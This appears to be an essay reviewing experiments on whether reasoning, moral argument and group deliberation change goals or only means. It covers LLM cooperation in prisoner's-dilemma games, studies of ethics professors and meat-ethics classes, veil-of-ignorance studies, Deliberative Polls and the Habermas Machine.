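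Gemini's behaviour also depended heavily on how the game was presented. In de Melo's experiment, Gemini 3 cooperated to the end with partners who had good reputations. In Affonso's, where players had no faces or reputations and the choices were labelled with neutral letters, it never cooperated to the end. If a last-round choice expresses a goal, then the way a game is presented can bring out or suppress that goal.

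Affonso's results come closest here to testing whether ability and aims vary independently. The models scored much alike at coordinating with others and at anticipating several moves of an opponent's reasoning, yet they cooperated at very different rates. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. This fits the orthogonality thesis, but it would also fit a moderate link between skill and cooperation that the differences between developers obscured. There are hints of such a link, since Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%, and GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the small GPT-5 models. But the larger models in these comparisons played only against fixed strategies, once per condition, while the small ones also played against each other, so the gap may partly reflect the difference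 in opponents.

A model can cooperate often without reasoning well or having good values. Among the open-source models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at very high rates whether or not they kept the same partner. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, which is the opposite of what people do and of what would earn a higher payoff.

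### Reasoning about old grievances

In some experiments the instructions fix the goal, so only the means can vary. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play each other in games of up to 500 rounds. They instructed the agents to aim for the highest total reward in the long run and told them the chance of another round was 99%. Under those conditions, a selfish agent with a reciprocating partner should nearly always cooperate.

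Many AI models cooperated less when they could see a long record of past moves. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemmas when it could see the last two rounds, but in only 21% when it could see the last 80. Cooperation declined in this way in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the record and provokes more. When they replaced 78 of the 80 past rounds with invented ones in which everybody had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered, so the record's content, rather than its length, caused the decline.

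Written reasoning often made this worse. In its hardest game, with 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered immediately, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Its written reasoning tended to list past defections, which made another one easier to justify. The agents' instructions were to seek long-run rewards, and this was bad reasoning by that standard. Gemma-3-12B's reward in one game fell by about 40% as its cooperation collapsed.

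Liu and colleagues increased cooperation with a different kind of reasoning. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning about the long-term consequences of a choice in a public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It rose from 35% to 100% in a trust game that the training examples did not include. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may partly have learned just to cooperate.

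Something similar could plausibly happen with people. A leader who prepares for a summit by reading the full history of her rival's broken promises will have more accurate beliefs about the past than one who skims it. She may also be more likely to start another round of retaliation that does her country more harm than good.

### Reasoning or training

Comparisons between an old model and a new one can't show whether reasoning made the difference, because developers change the training data, the size of the model and its safety training at the same time. De Melo and colleagues say as much about their own results. When they cut the time their newer models spent thinking, the models still did better in the harmony game than the older generation, so some of the improvement probably came from training. The following comparisons change the amount of reasoning and keep the model the same, or nearly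 so:

| Model | Change | Cooperation with less → more reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 written steps | 96% → 33% | Li and Shirado |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public goods game | Extended thinking | 99% → 93% | Li and Shirado |
| o3-mini | Low to high setting | 9.3 → 12.6 tokens out of 20 | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking version | 28.5% → 26.5% | Affonso |
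| Llama-3.3-70B, 80 past rounds in view | Written reasoning | 100% → 6.9% | Liu and colleagues |

Reasoning by itself can clearly change what a model does. The drops in cooperation for GPT-4o and Llama are far too large to be chance, and training can't explain them because it didn't change. But the effect is small for Claude and Gemini, and it goes the other way for o3-mini. In Affonso's survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking differs from the version without it by half a percentage point. His ordinary models also wrote a few words of explanation before choosing, so his comparisons are between some reasoning and more. The figures for Llama and GPT-4o come from the conditions that hurt cooperation most, and other games might have given smaller drops.

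Training can change how much models cooperate at least as much as thinking harder can. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models, even though both companies were making their models more capable. He suspects that much of the difference comes from how developers teach models good conduct, though a survey of finished models can't establish that.

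Li and Shirado guess at why reasoning models in particular might be greedy. Some of the techniques behind these models go back to programs that played poker, where one player can win only what another loses. A model that learned to reason from such problems might treat every game as a contest. If that is right, o1's selfishness came from the particular way its developers trained it to reason, and a model trained differently might reason just as long and give more.

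### A few seconds of thought

None of these experiments asked players to think about what they wanted. Rand's participants thought about how much to contribute, and the instructions gave them no reason to ask whether they cared too much about money. The model o1 took 26 seconds on average to answer. The optimistic argument about a ruler with a superintelligent adviser relies on decades of reflection and criticism, so it is neither weakened by a null result from a time-pressure study nor supported by models that cooperate in harmony games.

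The experiments are more direct evidence on the claim that better planning makes selfish actors behave well, and they suggest that it does so only when good behaviour benefits them. The dictator game would suit an experiment on whether an hour of reflection changes people's goals, because researchers would not need to measure what each player expects her partner to do.

Cooperation also depends heavily on whether leaders believe they are in a one-shot game or a repeated one. Governments normally expect to deal with each other for a long time, which favours cooperation even between selfish leaders. A technology expected to give one side a permanent lead would weaken that expectation, since the winner would no longer need the loser's goodwill. With the payoffs in the table above, a selfish leader facing a rival who never forgives a defection should cooperate if she sees a 70% chance of another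 round. If an honest adviser convinces her that the chance is only 30%, she should defect, even though her goal is the same.

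## Whether moral argument changes what people do

Ethics professors spend their careers thinking about which goals are worth having and what people owe one another. No laboratory volunteer comes as close to the decades of reflection that optimists hope for in a ruler. If such thinking changes what people do, ethicists should behave differently from professors who have spent as long on chemistry or French history.

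### Ethics professors

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. It covered eight matters: voting, joining academic societies, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and filling in questionnaires honestly. The study relied heavily on self-reports, although on some issues the researchers could compare these with direct measures of behaviour.

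The ethicists had stricter views on some of these matters. About 60% of them called it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors from other departments. But their reports of whether they had eaten meat at their last evening meal did not differ detectably from those of the other groups. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), ethicists did not behave significantly better than the two comparison groups on any issue. They also did not consistently live up to their own opinions. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest link between opinion and conduct for voting, but the weakest for charitable giving.

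People may flatter themselves in surveys, so other studies in the series looked at behaviour such as stealing library books, littering and being rude at conferences. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists on average behave indistinguishably from other professors. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), Schönegger and Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They found almost the same results, except that the ethicists there were more likely than other professors to be vegetarian.

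These studies compare people who chose different careers, so they can't show how studying ethics affected anyone. Perhaps people drawn to ethics start out worse than average and reflection brings them up to the average. Perhaps ethicists changed as students and have changed little since. Or perhaps most people try to be about as good as those around them, in which case an ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong may still eat it if her colleagues do.

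Even so, the answers about meat are a problem for the view that accepting a moral conclusion is enough to make a person act on it. Danaher expected committed moral realists to say that moral beliefs would override contrary desires. For many of these professors, moral beliefs apparently did not override the desire to eat meat at dinner.

### One class on eating meat

Researchers can avoid the problem of career choice by deciding who studies what. Schwitzgebel's (2013) review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four studies directly about conduct, two on honesty in laboratories and two on donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

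Schwitzgebel then ran an experiment with two other philosophers, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, which they describe in a paper also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* Cokelet and Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating meat, predicted that students who studied the subject would buy substantially less meat. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

The study took place in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017, with 1,332 students enrolled. For one week, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. Students in these groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering that factory farming causes, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory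 farms. The other groups read an article in which Peter Singer argues that people should give to effective charities instead of spending money on luxuries. Students did not know beforehand which topic their group would get, but the assignment was only partly random.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know this and so could not have changed their purchases to please the researchers. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups.

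Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. The researchers found one student who clearly bought meat before the class and stopped afterwards. The fall in meat purchases came from many students each buying a little less.

A second measure showed no effect. The researchers sent each student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 90% of those who used it bought meat, whichever topic they had studied. But students redeemed only 373 vouchers, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the receipts. Lowering the odds of buying meat by that much would have reduced the figure only from 90% to about 87.5%.

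### The film and the instructors

All the instructors of the 2017 meat classes were vegetarians, and more than half of their students had watched at least some of the film. Either could have caused the change. In a follow-up in autumn 2019, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) had everyone in three courses read Rachels. About half the groups watched the film before their discussion, while the rest had only the discussion, which instructors tried to keep fairly unemotional. This time, most of the instructors were not vegetarians. The comparison group was 226 students taking none of the courses, so the researchers had not randomly assigned students to study meat ethics or not.

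| Group | All purchases with meat, before → after | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 28.1% → 24.8% | 51.6% → 45.3% |
| 2017, studied charity | 27.9% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 51.9% |
| 2019, article and film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |
| 2019, article without film | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |

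The fall was largest among students who saw the film. Without the film, the fall in all purchases only just reached statistical significance, and the fall in larger purchases could easily be due to chance. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the courses, which gave them about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2017.

Yet the film made no detectable difference to what students said. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the groups that saw the film and from 37% to 56% in those that didn't. At the end of class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours. In the groups that saw the film, 36% pledged, compared with 41% in the others.

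Meat fell from 28% to 23% of purchases among students with non-vegetarian instructors and from 30% to 23% among those with vegetarian instructors. So the instructor's own diet probably mattered little, and the film may have been unnecessary. The researchers still could not separate the effect of the argument from the effects of the facts in the article and the influence of classmates. The share of students who took the pledge ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, and in one class a student announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

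### What changed in the students

Rachels combines a claim about how farms treat animals with a claim about what could justify that treatment. A student who already thought it wrong to hurt animals for trivial reasons might have learned from him how much farmed animals suffer. Another might have known this for years without connecting it to what she ate. Both would be acting on a value they already had. A third student, who had never cared about animals, might have started to care. The receipts would look the same for all three, but the third case is probably the least common after one class.

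It isn't clear that a change of moral opinion changed the students' diets. In the first experiment, opinions about factory farming accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much meat students bought afterwards. In the follow-up, the share of students who called eating meat unethical rose by 17 percentage points. After the class, 35% of these students' larger purchases included meat, compared with 50% for the other students. If that opinion caused the whole 15-point gap, its spread would have lowered meat purchases by roughly 2.6 points ($0.17 \times 15$), but they fell by 9 points.

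A seven-point scale is a crude measure of opinion, so the true contribution may be larger. The rest could have come from students who already disapproved of factory farming deciding to act, from disgust, or from students learning that people they liked were giving up meat.

In other cases, people change their intentions but not their conduct. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute documentary in three randomised experiments. The documentary produced very large changes in what people intended to eat but did not change what they ate. A leader who tells her adviser that an argument has persuaded her may be sincere and still give the same orders.

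### Arguments for giving

Singer's best-known argument begins with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer holds that distance makes no moral difference, so people should also make small sacrifices to save children in other countries.

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) gave people a version of this argument along with an evolutionary explanation of why people favour nearby victims. The explanation was meant to undermine that preference. The argument increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a picture of a single child in need, a well-tested emotional appeal.

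The evolutionary explanation concerns a preference that a person might hold for its own sake. Someone who cared more about neighbours than about strangers abroad, and stopped after learning where that preference came from, would have changed a final goal. But someone who already believed that every child matters, and had merely felt more for those she could see, would make the same donation without changing her goals. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the preference for neighbours also disappeared from decisions unrelated to charity.

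Such arguments don't always work. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (2025), which describes three further donation experiments, calls the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive and notes that some appeals have worked better than others. The students at Riverside who read Singer on charity were no more likely than their classmates to condemn luxurious spending, and they were less likely to say they would avoid it. They may have resented being lectured, or they may have seen that the argument applied to their own spending, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

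Careful thinking can also reduce generosity. People tend to give more to help one named victim than to help many described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested what happens when people notice this tendency. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they ran four field experiments in which they gave each person five one-dollar bills, a letter from a charity and an envelope for an anonymous donation. In one experiment, they told people about the bias before asking for money. In another, they added statistics to the story of a single victim.

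People led to think analytically gave less to a single victim and no more to many victims, so the charity raised less money. The researchers concluded that "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness" (quoted in The Psychologist).

These participants had learned a fact about themselves, that they were treating lives unequally. As with the woman and her three job offers, they could work out by logic that something had to change, but not what. They could have become consistent by caring more about the many, but instead they became more consistent by giving less to the one. A minister who would risk a great deal for one hostage and very little for a distant famine could resolve the conflict in the same way. Her values needn't have changed, because if she was acting out of sympathy for the hostage, the statistics might simply have weakened that feeling.

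### Deciding without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned this idea into an exercise and tested it in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants.

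Suppose a hospital has enough oxygen to save either one patient or five others. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of survival if the hospital saves the five, and a one-in-six chance if it saves the one. Even if she is completely selfish, she should want it to save the five. Huang and colleagues had participants work through a problem in this way before asking them the ordinary question of what someone should do. These participants were more likely than others to choose the option that did the most good overall in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one and a question about policy for self-driving cars. They were also more likely to choose the more effective of two charities, which was the study's one real decision. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including practice with probabilities and taking other people's perspectives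 in general.

The veil-of-ignorance exercise needn't give people new facts. It also doesn't require them to care more about others, because self-interest behind the veil leads to the impartial answer. They do need a reason to stick to that answer once they know who they are, and for most people this is probably a sense of fairness they already have.

Suppose both leaders in the technology race value victory at 100, the agreement at 60, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. A leader who didn't know which country she led would have an even chance of winning any race that didn't end in catastrophe. Racing would be worth at most 50 to her, so she would sign the agreement however low the risk of catastrophe. But if she knows that she leads the stronger country and puts the risk at 10%, racing is worth 90 to her, more than the agreement. Imagining that she doesn't know which country she leads will therefore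 restrain her only if she cares about being fair to her rival.

Moral reasoning can lead people to say they support a policy that goes against their own interests. During the pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked 414 people whether hospitals should give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, since this would be expected to save more years of life. They then repeated the study with 1,276 people. Older participants opposed the policy but came to favour it after considering what they would want if they didn't know their own age. The study measured only what participants said, and none of them had to give up a ventilator.

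### Reasons people already have an answer to

Reading reasons against a decision has much less effect than working out an answer for oneself, as participants did in the veil experiments. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both, and then choose again. People who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones, but most people kept their first choice whatever they read. In another experiment with the same design, participants also rated the reasons on their own side as better.

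That could be bias, but careful people might respond the same way. Philosophers design these dilemmas with strong considerations on both sides, and someone who has already thought of the obvious objections has no reason to change her mind when she reads them. Stanley's participants also judged imaginary cases, so their answers show how firmly people hold a moral judgement, not whether they would act on it.

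Moral judgements change by themselves. Rehren (2020) compared people's judgements on several kinds of moral question at different times and found that reasons could not easily explain the changes. A researcher who gives people an argument and questions them again a month later therefore needs a comparison group. Without one, the researcher may credit the argument with changes that would have happened anyway.

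Schwitzgebel and his colleagues chose meat-eating as their topic partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unstable. A minister who has defended her position in public for ten years is more like Stanley's participants, who had committed themselves before they read the reasons.

### Slow change and cheap change

A defender of moral argument can reply that most of these studies ended too soon, since people may need years to absorb an argument. The donation and veil experiments measured decisions made in a single session. The meat experiments lasted longer. In the first, the effect showed no sign of fading, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that it lasted at least several weeks. In the second, the receipts covered about two months after the class, and the pandemic prevented a longer follow-up.

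The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante gave about half of ten economics classes at Occidental College a 55-minute lesson on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it, and followed students for a full academic year. Accounts of the result differ. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% among students who had the lesson, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet* reports that the effect weakened after the first semester but remained statistically significant all year. A later analysis of a climate lesson for students, covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, found a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of a reversal.

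So the effect of a single lesson can last for years, at least when the lesson is about climate and health. But these students mostly learned facts, and a student who eats less meat to protect her health has changed only a means. There is no comparable record for an argument about values. The closest evidence comes from the ethics professors, who have spent decades on moral argument. If it changed behavior slowly but reliably, it should have produced more than vegetarianism among the German-speaking ones.

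Another reply is that moral argument works only when acting on it requires little sacrifice. That would fit the contrast at Riverside, where students ate less meat but resisted the suggestion that they give up luxuries. It would also fit the Occidental study. Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* points out that the college always offered plant-based meals, at the same price as the others, and that students didn't have to work out how to cook them. A leader who gave up a race she expected to win would make a far larger sacrifice.

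None of these experiments varied the cost of avoiding meat, though a campus restaurant could easily do so. Before and after a class, it could charge different prices for the vegetarian option and record how much more students would pay to avoid meat. Suppose a student would pay 50 cents more before the class and two dollars more afterwards. If her beliefs about farms, her health and her classmates' opinions had stayed the same, she would have come to care more about the animals, and the extra $1.50 would measure how much more.

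## What group deliberation changes

The students at Riverside discussed the ethics of meat in groups. In one class, a student announced that they would take the pledge, which seemed to lead others to do the same. Leaders also do much of their reasoning with other people, including cabinets, advisers and rival delegations. In group deliberation, people weigh information and arguments together in a structured discussion. They may learn facts, have to answer objections, and meet people whom their decisions affect. They may also drift towards what the others already think.

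### How a Deliberative Poll works

An ordinary poll records what people think about issues they may hardly have considered. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll to find out what they would think if they had time, good information and people to argue with. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure.

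The organisers survey a random sample of the population. They prepare a briefing that gives the best arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee of people with opposing views checks it for balance. The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, in small, randomly assigned groups. Moderators trained to hide their own views make sure each group covers the arguments on both sides. The groups also agree on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again, in confidence. The participants never vote, and nobody asks them to reach a joint decision.

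Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or attending the weekend. People's answers can change because of news or chance, even without deliberation. Suppose a man's support for a proposal is about 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, but he writes 10 on some days and 8 on others. If researchers pick out everyone who wrote 10 and ask them again, the average will fall even if nobody has thought about the question since. The control group shows how much change to expect from news and chance alone.

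The control group can't show which part of the Deliberative Poll weekend changed participants' minds, because its members attended none of it. Other Deliberative Polls have tested the parts separately, and Fishkin and colleagues say that people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a four-day event called America in One Room. The voters discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups of about 13 that stayed together throughout. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at home.

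The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of each party took the most extreme position, at opposite ends of the scale, and that most of the members of each party who had an opinion were on their party's side of the scale. On 20 of these 26, Democrats and Republicans either moved significantly closer together, compared with the control group, or ended up on the same side. Some of the shifts were very large:

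| Proposal | Party | Support before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% → 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% → 40% |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children | Republicans | 36% → 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% → 62% |
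| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% → 59% |
| Give every newborn a government bond to use at 18 | Democrats | 62% → 21% |

The Democrats' reasons were mostly about means. They worried about adding to the national debt and about setting a single minimum wage for places with very different living costs. A Democrat who still wanted to give poor children a good start in life could have decided that a bond for every newborn was an expensive way to do it.

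The shifts on immigration are harder to interpret. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their experiences into the discussion. A Republican who listened to them may have learned that undocumented immigrants were different from what he had imagined, or he may have begun to care more about what happened to those immigrants. Participants reported on the questionnaire which policies they supported, so his answers would look the same either way.

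Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by adding questions that tell people which facts to assume. They might ask, "If 10,000 more refugees would cost each taxpayer $5 a year and have no effect on crime, would you admit them?" If people's answers changed over the weekend, new beliefs about taxes or crime could not be the reason.

The participants also came to dislike their opponents less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues explain this with an old theory of prejudice, according to which contact between groups reduces hostility when they meet as equals, share a task, cooperate on it and have an institution's support.

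A rating of 35 is still cold, but this result may come closer to a change of goals than the shifts in policy do, since people often care more about those they like. However, someone can enjoy an opponent's company without being willing to give up anything for her. A dictator game with a partner from the other party, played before and after the weekend, would test whether participants had become more willing to give money to an opponent.

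Averages can also hide what happened to individuals. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose asking whether deliberation moves everyone in parallel or changes who agrees with whom, and they take their data from two online Deliberative Polls that covered 32 countries and had 6,342 and 1,529 participants. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, it is

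$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order and $D$ is the number who swap places. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a discussion. If they rate it 3, 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, every pair has kept its order and $\tau$ is 1. If their new ratings are 4, 3, 6 and 5, the average and the spread are exactly the same as in the first case, but two of the six pairs have swapped and $\tau$ is one third.

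One piece of news or a general pressure to be moderate could easily produce the first pattern. The second suggests that people drew different conclusions from the discussion. Their goals may not have changed, though, because people with different goals can respond differently to the same fact, as the three leaders in the technology race did to the same forecast.

### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020. They combined answers to the 26 polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they were before the weekend, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. By then they had spent ten months with their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election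 campaign.

Surprisingly, in October 2020, a year after the event, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group preferred him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. The groups could still have differed from the start, so a second analysis is more informative. The researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their background and earlier opinions, including their opinions of the two candidates. The model was about right for most participants. It underestimated support for Biden mainly among people who had scored between 3 and 5 before the weekend, a little to the left of centre.

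Fishkin and colleagues think that deliberation made people more engaged in politics. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to, and became better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress. If this engagement explains the effect on voting, much of that effect came from people with mildly liberal views learning which candidate was closer to them, which would have made them better at pursuing goals they already had.

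An article in the magazine Persuasion attributes a larger effect to deliberation. It says that participants voted overwhelmingly according to the policy preferences they held after deliberating, and that a 2021 event on climate and energy affected votes in the midterm elections a year later. But participants in the 2019 event had lost most of their new policy preferences by the summer before they voted. Either some of those preferences survived but were not captured by the July questions, or something else affected their votes.

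### Changes in values

If deliberation changed people's values, their opinions might move in the same direction on many different subjects. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked for this pattern in Deliberative Polls from the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. They collected 65 survey statements on which participants' opinions had shifted significantly. They had coders who did not know the hypotheses rate how well each statement fitted various values, then checked whether statements expressing a given value had gained support.

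Opinion moved no further towards left-wing statements than towards right-wing ones. Cosmopolitan statements, which favour cooperation across borders, gained some support. The correlation between how cosmopolitan a statement was and how far opinion moved towards it was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in opinion change. The correlations for egalitarian and collectivist statements were 0.17 and 0.11. Gastil and colleagues treat both as marginally significant, but with 65 statements, a correlation as high as 0.11 would occur by chance almost a fifth of the time.

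The pattern was much stronger among the 25 statements about matters of fact, such as the claim that more free trade means more jobs. Here the correlations were 0.43 for cosmopolitan statements and 0.53 for collectivist ones. Someone who becomes convinced that trade creates jobs will be friendlier to foreign trade, though her goals may not have changed. The 19 statements of personal opinion showed no comparable pattern, but with so few statements, the study could have detected only a strong one. It also left out every statement on which opinion had not moved, so it can't show how often people's values stayed the same.

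### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied the pattern of preferences across a group, which can change even when nobody adopts anyone else's view. Several Texas electricity companies had held Deliberative Polls on where their power should come from. Suppose their customers fall into three equal groups. The first ranks coal first, then gas, then wind. The second ranks gas first, then wind, then coal, and the third ranks wind first, then coal, then gas. Two thirds of customers then prefer coal to gas, two thirds prefer gas to wind, and two thirds prefer wind to coal. The majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the woman with three job offers, although each customer's own preferences are consistent.

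This can't happen if everybody sees the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Coal is then at one end (cheap and dirty), wind is at the other (clean and expensive), and gas is in between. People can still disagree about which is best, but each will like the alternatives less the further they are from her favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The customers who put wind first and gas last don't have single-peaked preferences, and without them the circle disappears.

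List and colleagues measured how close a group came to this condition by

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the group and $m$ is the largest number whose preferences are single-peaked on any one ordering of the alternatives. They had data on 13 issues from nine polls. On ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, $S$ rose by 13 percentage points on average. On the other three, which included the future of the British monarchy, it didn't rise at all, perhaps because people had already heard those debates. It rose by about 15 points among participants who ended up knowing a lot and by only 5 among the rest, so people were probably doing more than copying a politician's list.

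Although the participants came to share a view of what they were arguing about, they did not agree more about which option was best. By List and colleagues' measure, agreement on the favourite rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

In three of the Texas polls, participants ranked policies and also broad goals, such as low cost, environmental quality and not depending on any one source of energy. $S$ rose for the goal rankings too, from 31% to about 42% on average. These rankings come closest in the study to showing what people want, but most of the goals are instrumental, since few people want a diverse supply of electricity for its own sake. A participant who learned about power cuts could rank reliability higher without any change in what she ultimately wanted.

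A shared view of the dispute could still help leaders who don't intend to change their goals. If one government talks only about safety and another only about sovereignty, they may not notice a compromise that both would accept. They are more likely to notice it if they agree that the dispute is about how much risk to run for how much advantage.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people's policy preferences come to fit the values and beliefs they give as reasons. Its Deliberative Reason Index compares participants in pairs. Two people who agree about most of the relevant considerations should rank the policies similarly, and two who agree about few should rank them differently. The index is higher when more pairs fit this pattern. It rose in the vast majority of 19 forums, and it depended most on whether the organisers had first built the participants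 into a group with its own standards for discussion.

A higher score means that reasons and preferences are more consistent with each other, but either could have changed. A man who cares about clean air but opposes a petrol tax can become consistent by supporting the tax, deciding that clean air matters less than he thought, or persuading himself that petrol does little harm.

### When like-minded people deliberate

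David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran an experiment in Colorado in which liberals and conservatives discussed political questions in separate groups. Both the liberal and the conservative groups became more extreme. Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation, and Fishkin and colleagues summarise his two explanations for it.

One explanation is that members of a like-minded group know more arguments for their own side than against it. Suppose there are six good arguments for a proposal and six against, and each member of a group of supporters knows three for and one against. Between them, they may know all six for and only one or two against. Each member therefore hears several new reasons for what she already believed. She may weigh them all carefully and still end up further from the truth, because she has drawn sound inferences from a one-sided sample. The other explanation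 is that people compare themselves with those around them, and anyone who wants the group's approval has a reason to be at least as committed as the rest.

The Deliberative Poll weakens both effects. Random assignment mixes the groups, and the briefing, moderators and expert panels supply arguments members lack. Because nobody votes openly and the final questionnaire is confidential, participants can change their minds without telling anyone. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls and finds no routine or strong polarisation. Groups became very slightly more moderate, and their members' views became very slightly more alike. Members did not generally move towards the views of the socially advantaged members either.

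The two settings differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which feature matters most. Researchers could test this by keeping the briefing and the moderators but filling some groups with like-minded people, or by keeping the groups mixed but having them vote by a show of hands. The results would be useful to anyone designing how leaders get advice. A leader usually chooses her own advisers, and they state their opinions in front of her and one another, so her meetings are more like the Colorado groups than the Dallas ones.

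### AI as mediator and moderator

An AI system could supply some of what such meetings lack. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, in 2024, naming it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It takes group members' written opinions on a political question, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it in response to their criticism. In the experiments, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators.

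People may all accept a statement because they already agreed, or because it was carefully worded. Two delegations could both endorse "the responsible development of powerful AI" and then do opposite things. To find out whether the mediator had changed anything besides the text, researchers would have to give people a choice in which acting on the statement's vague terms meant giving up something specific.

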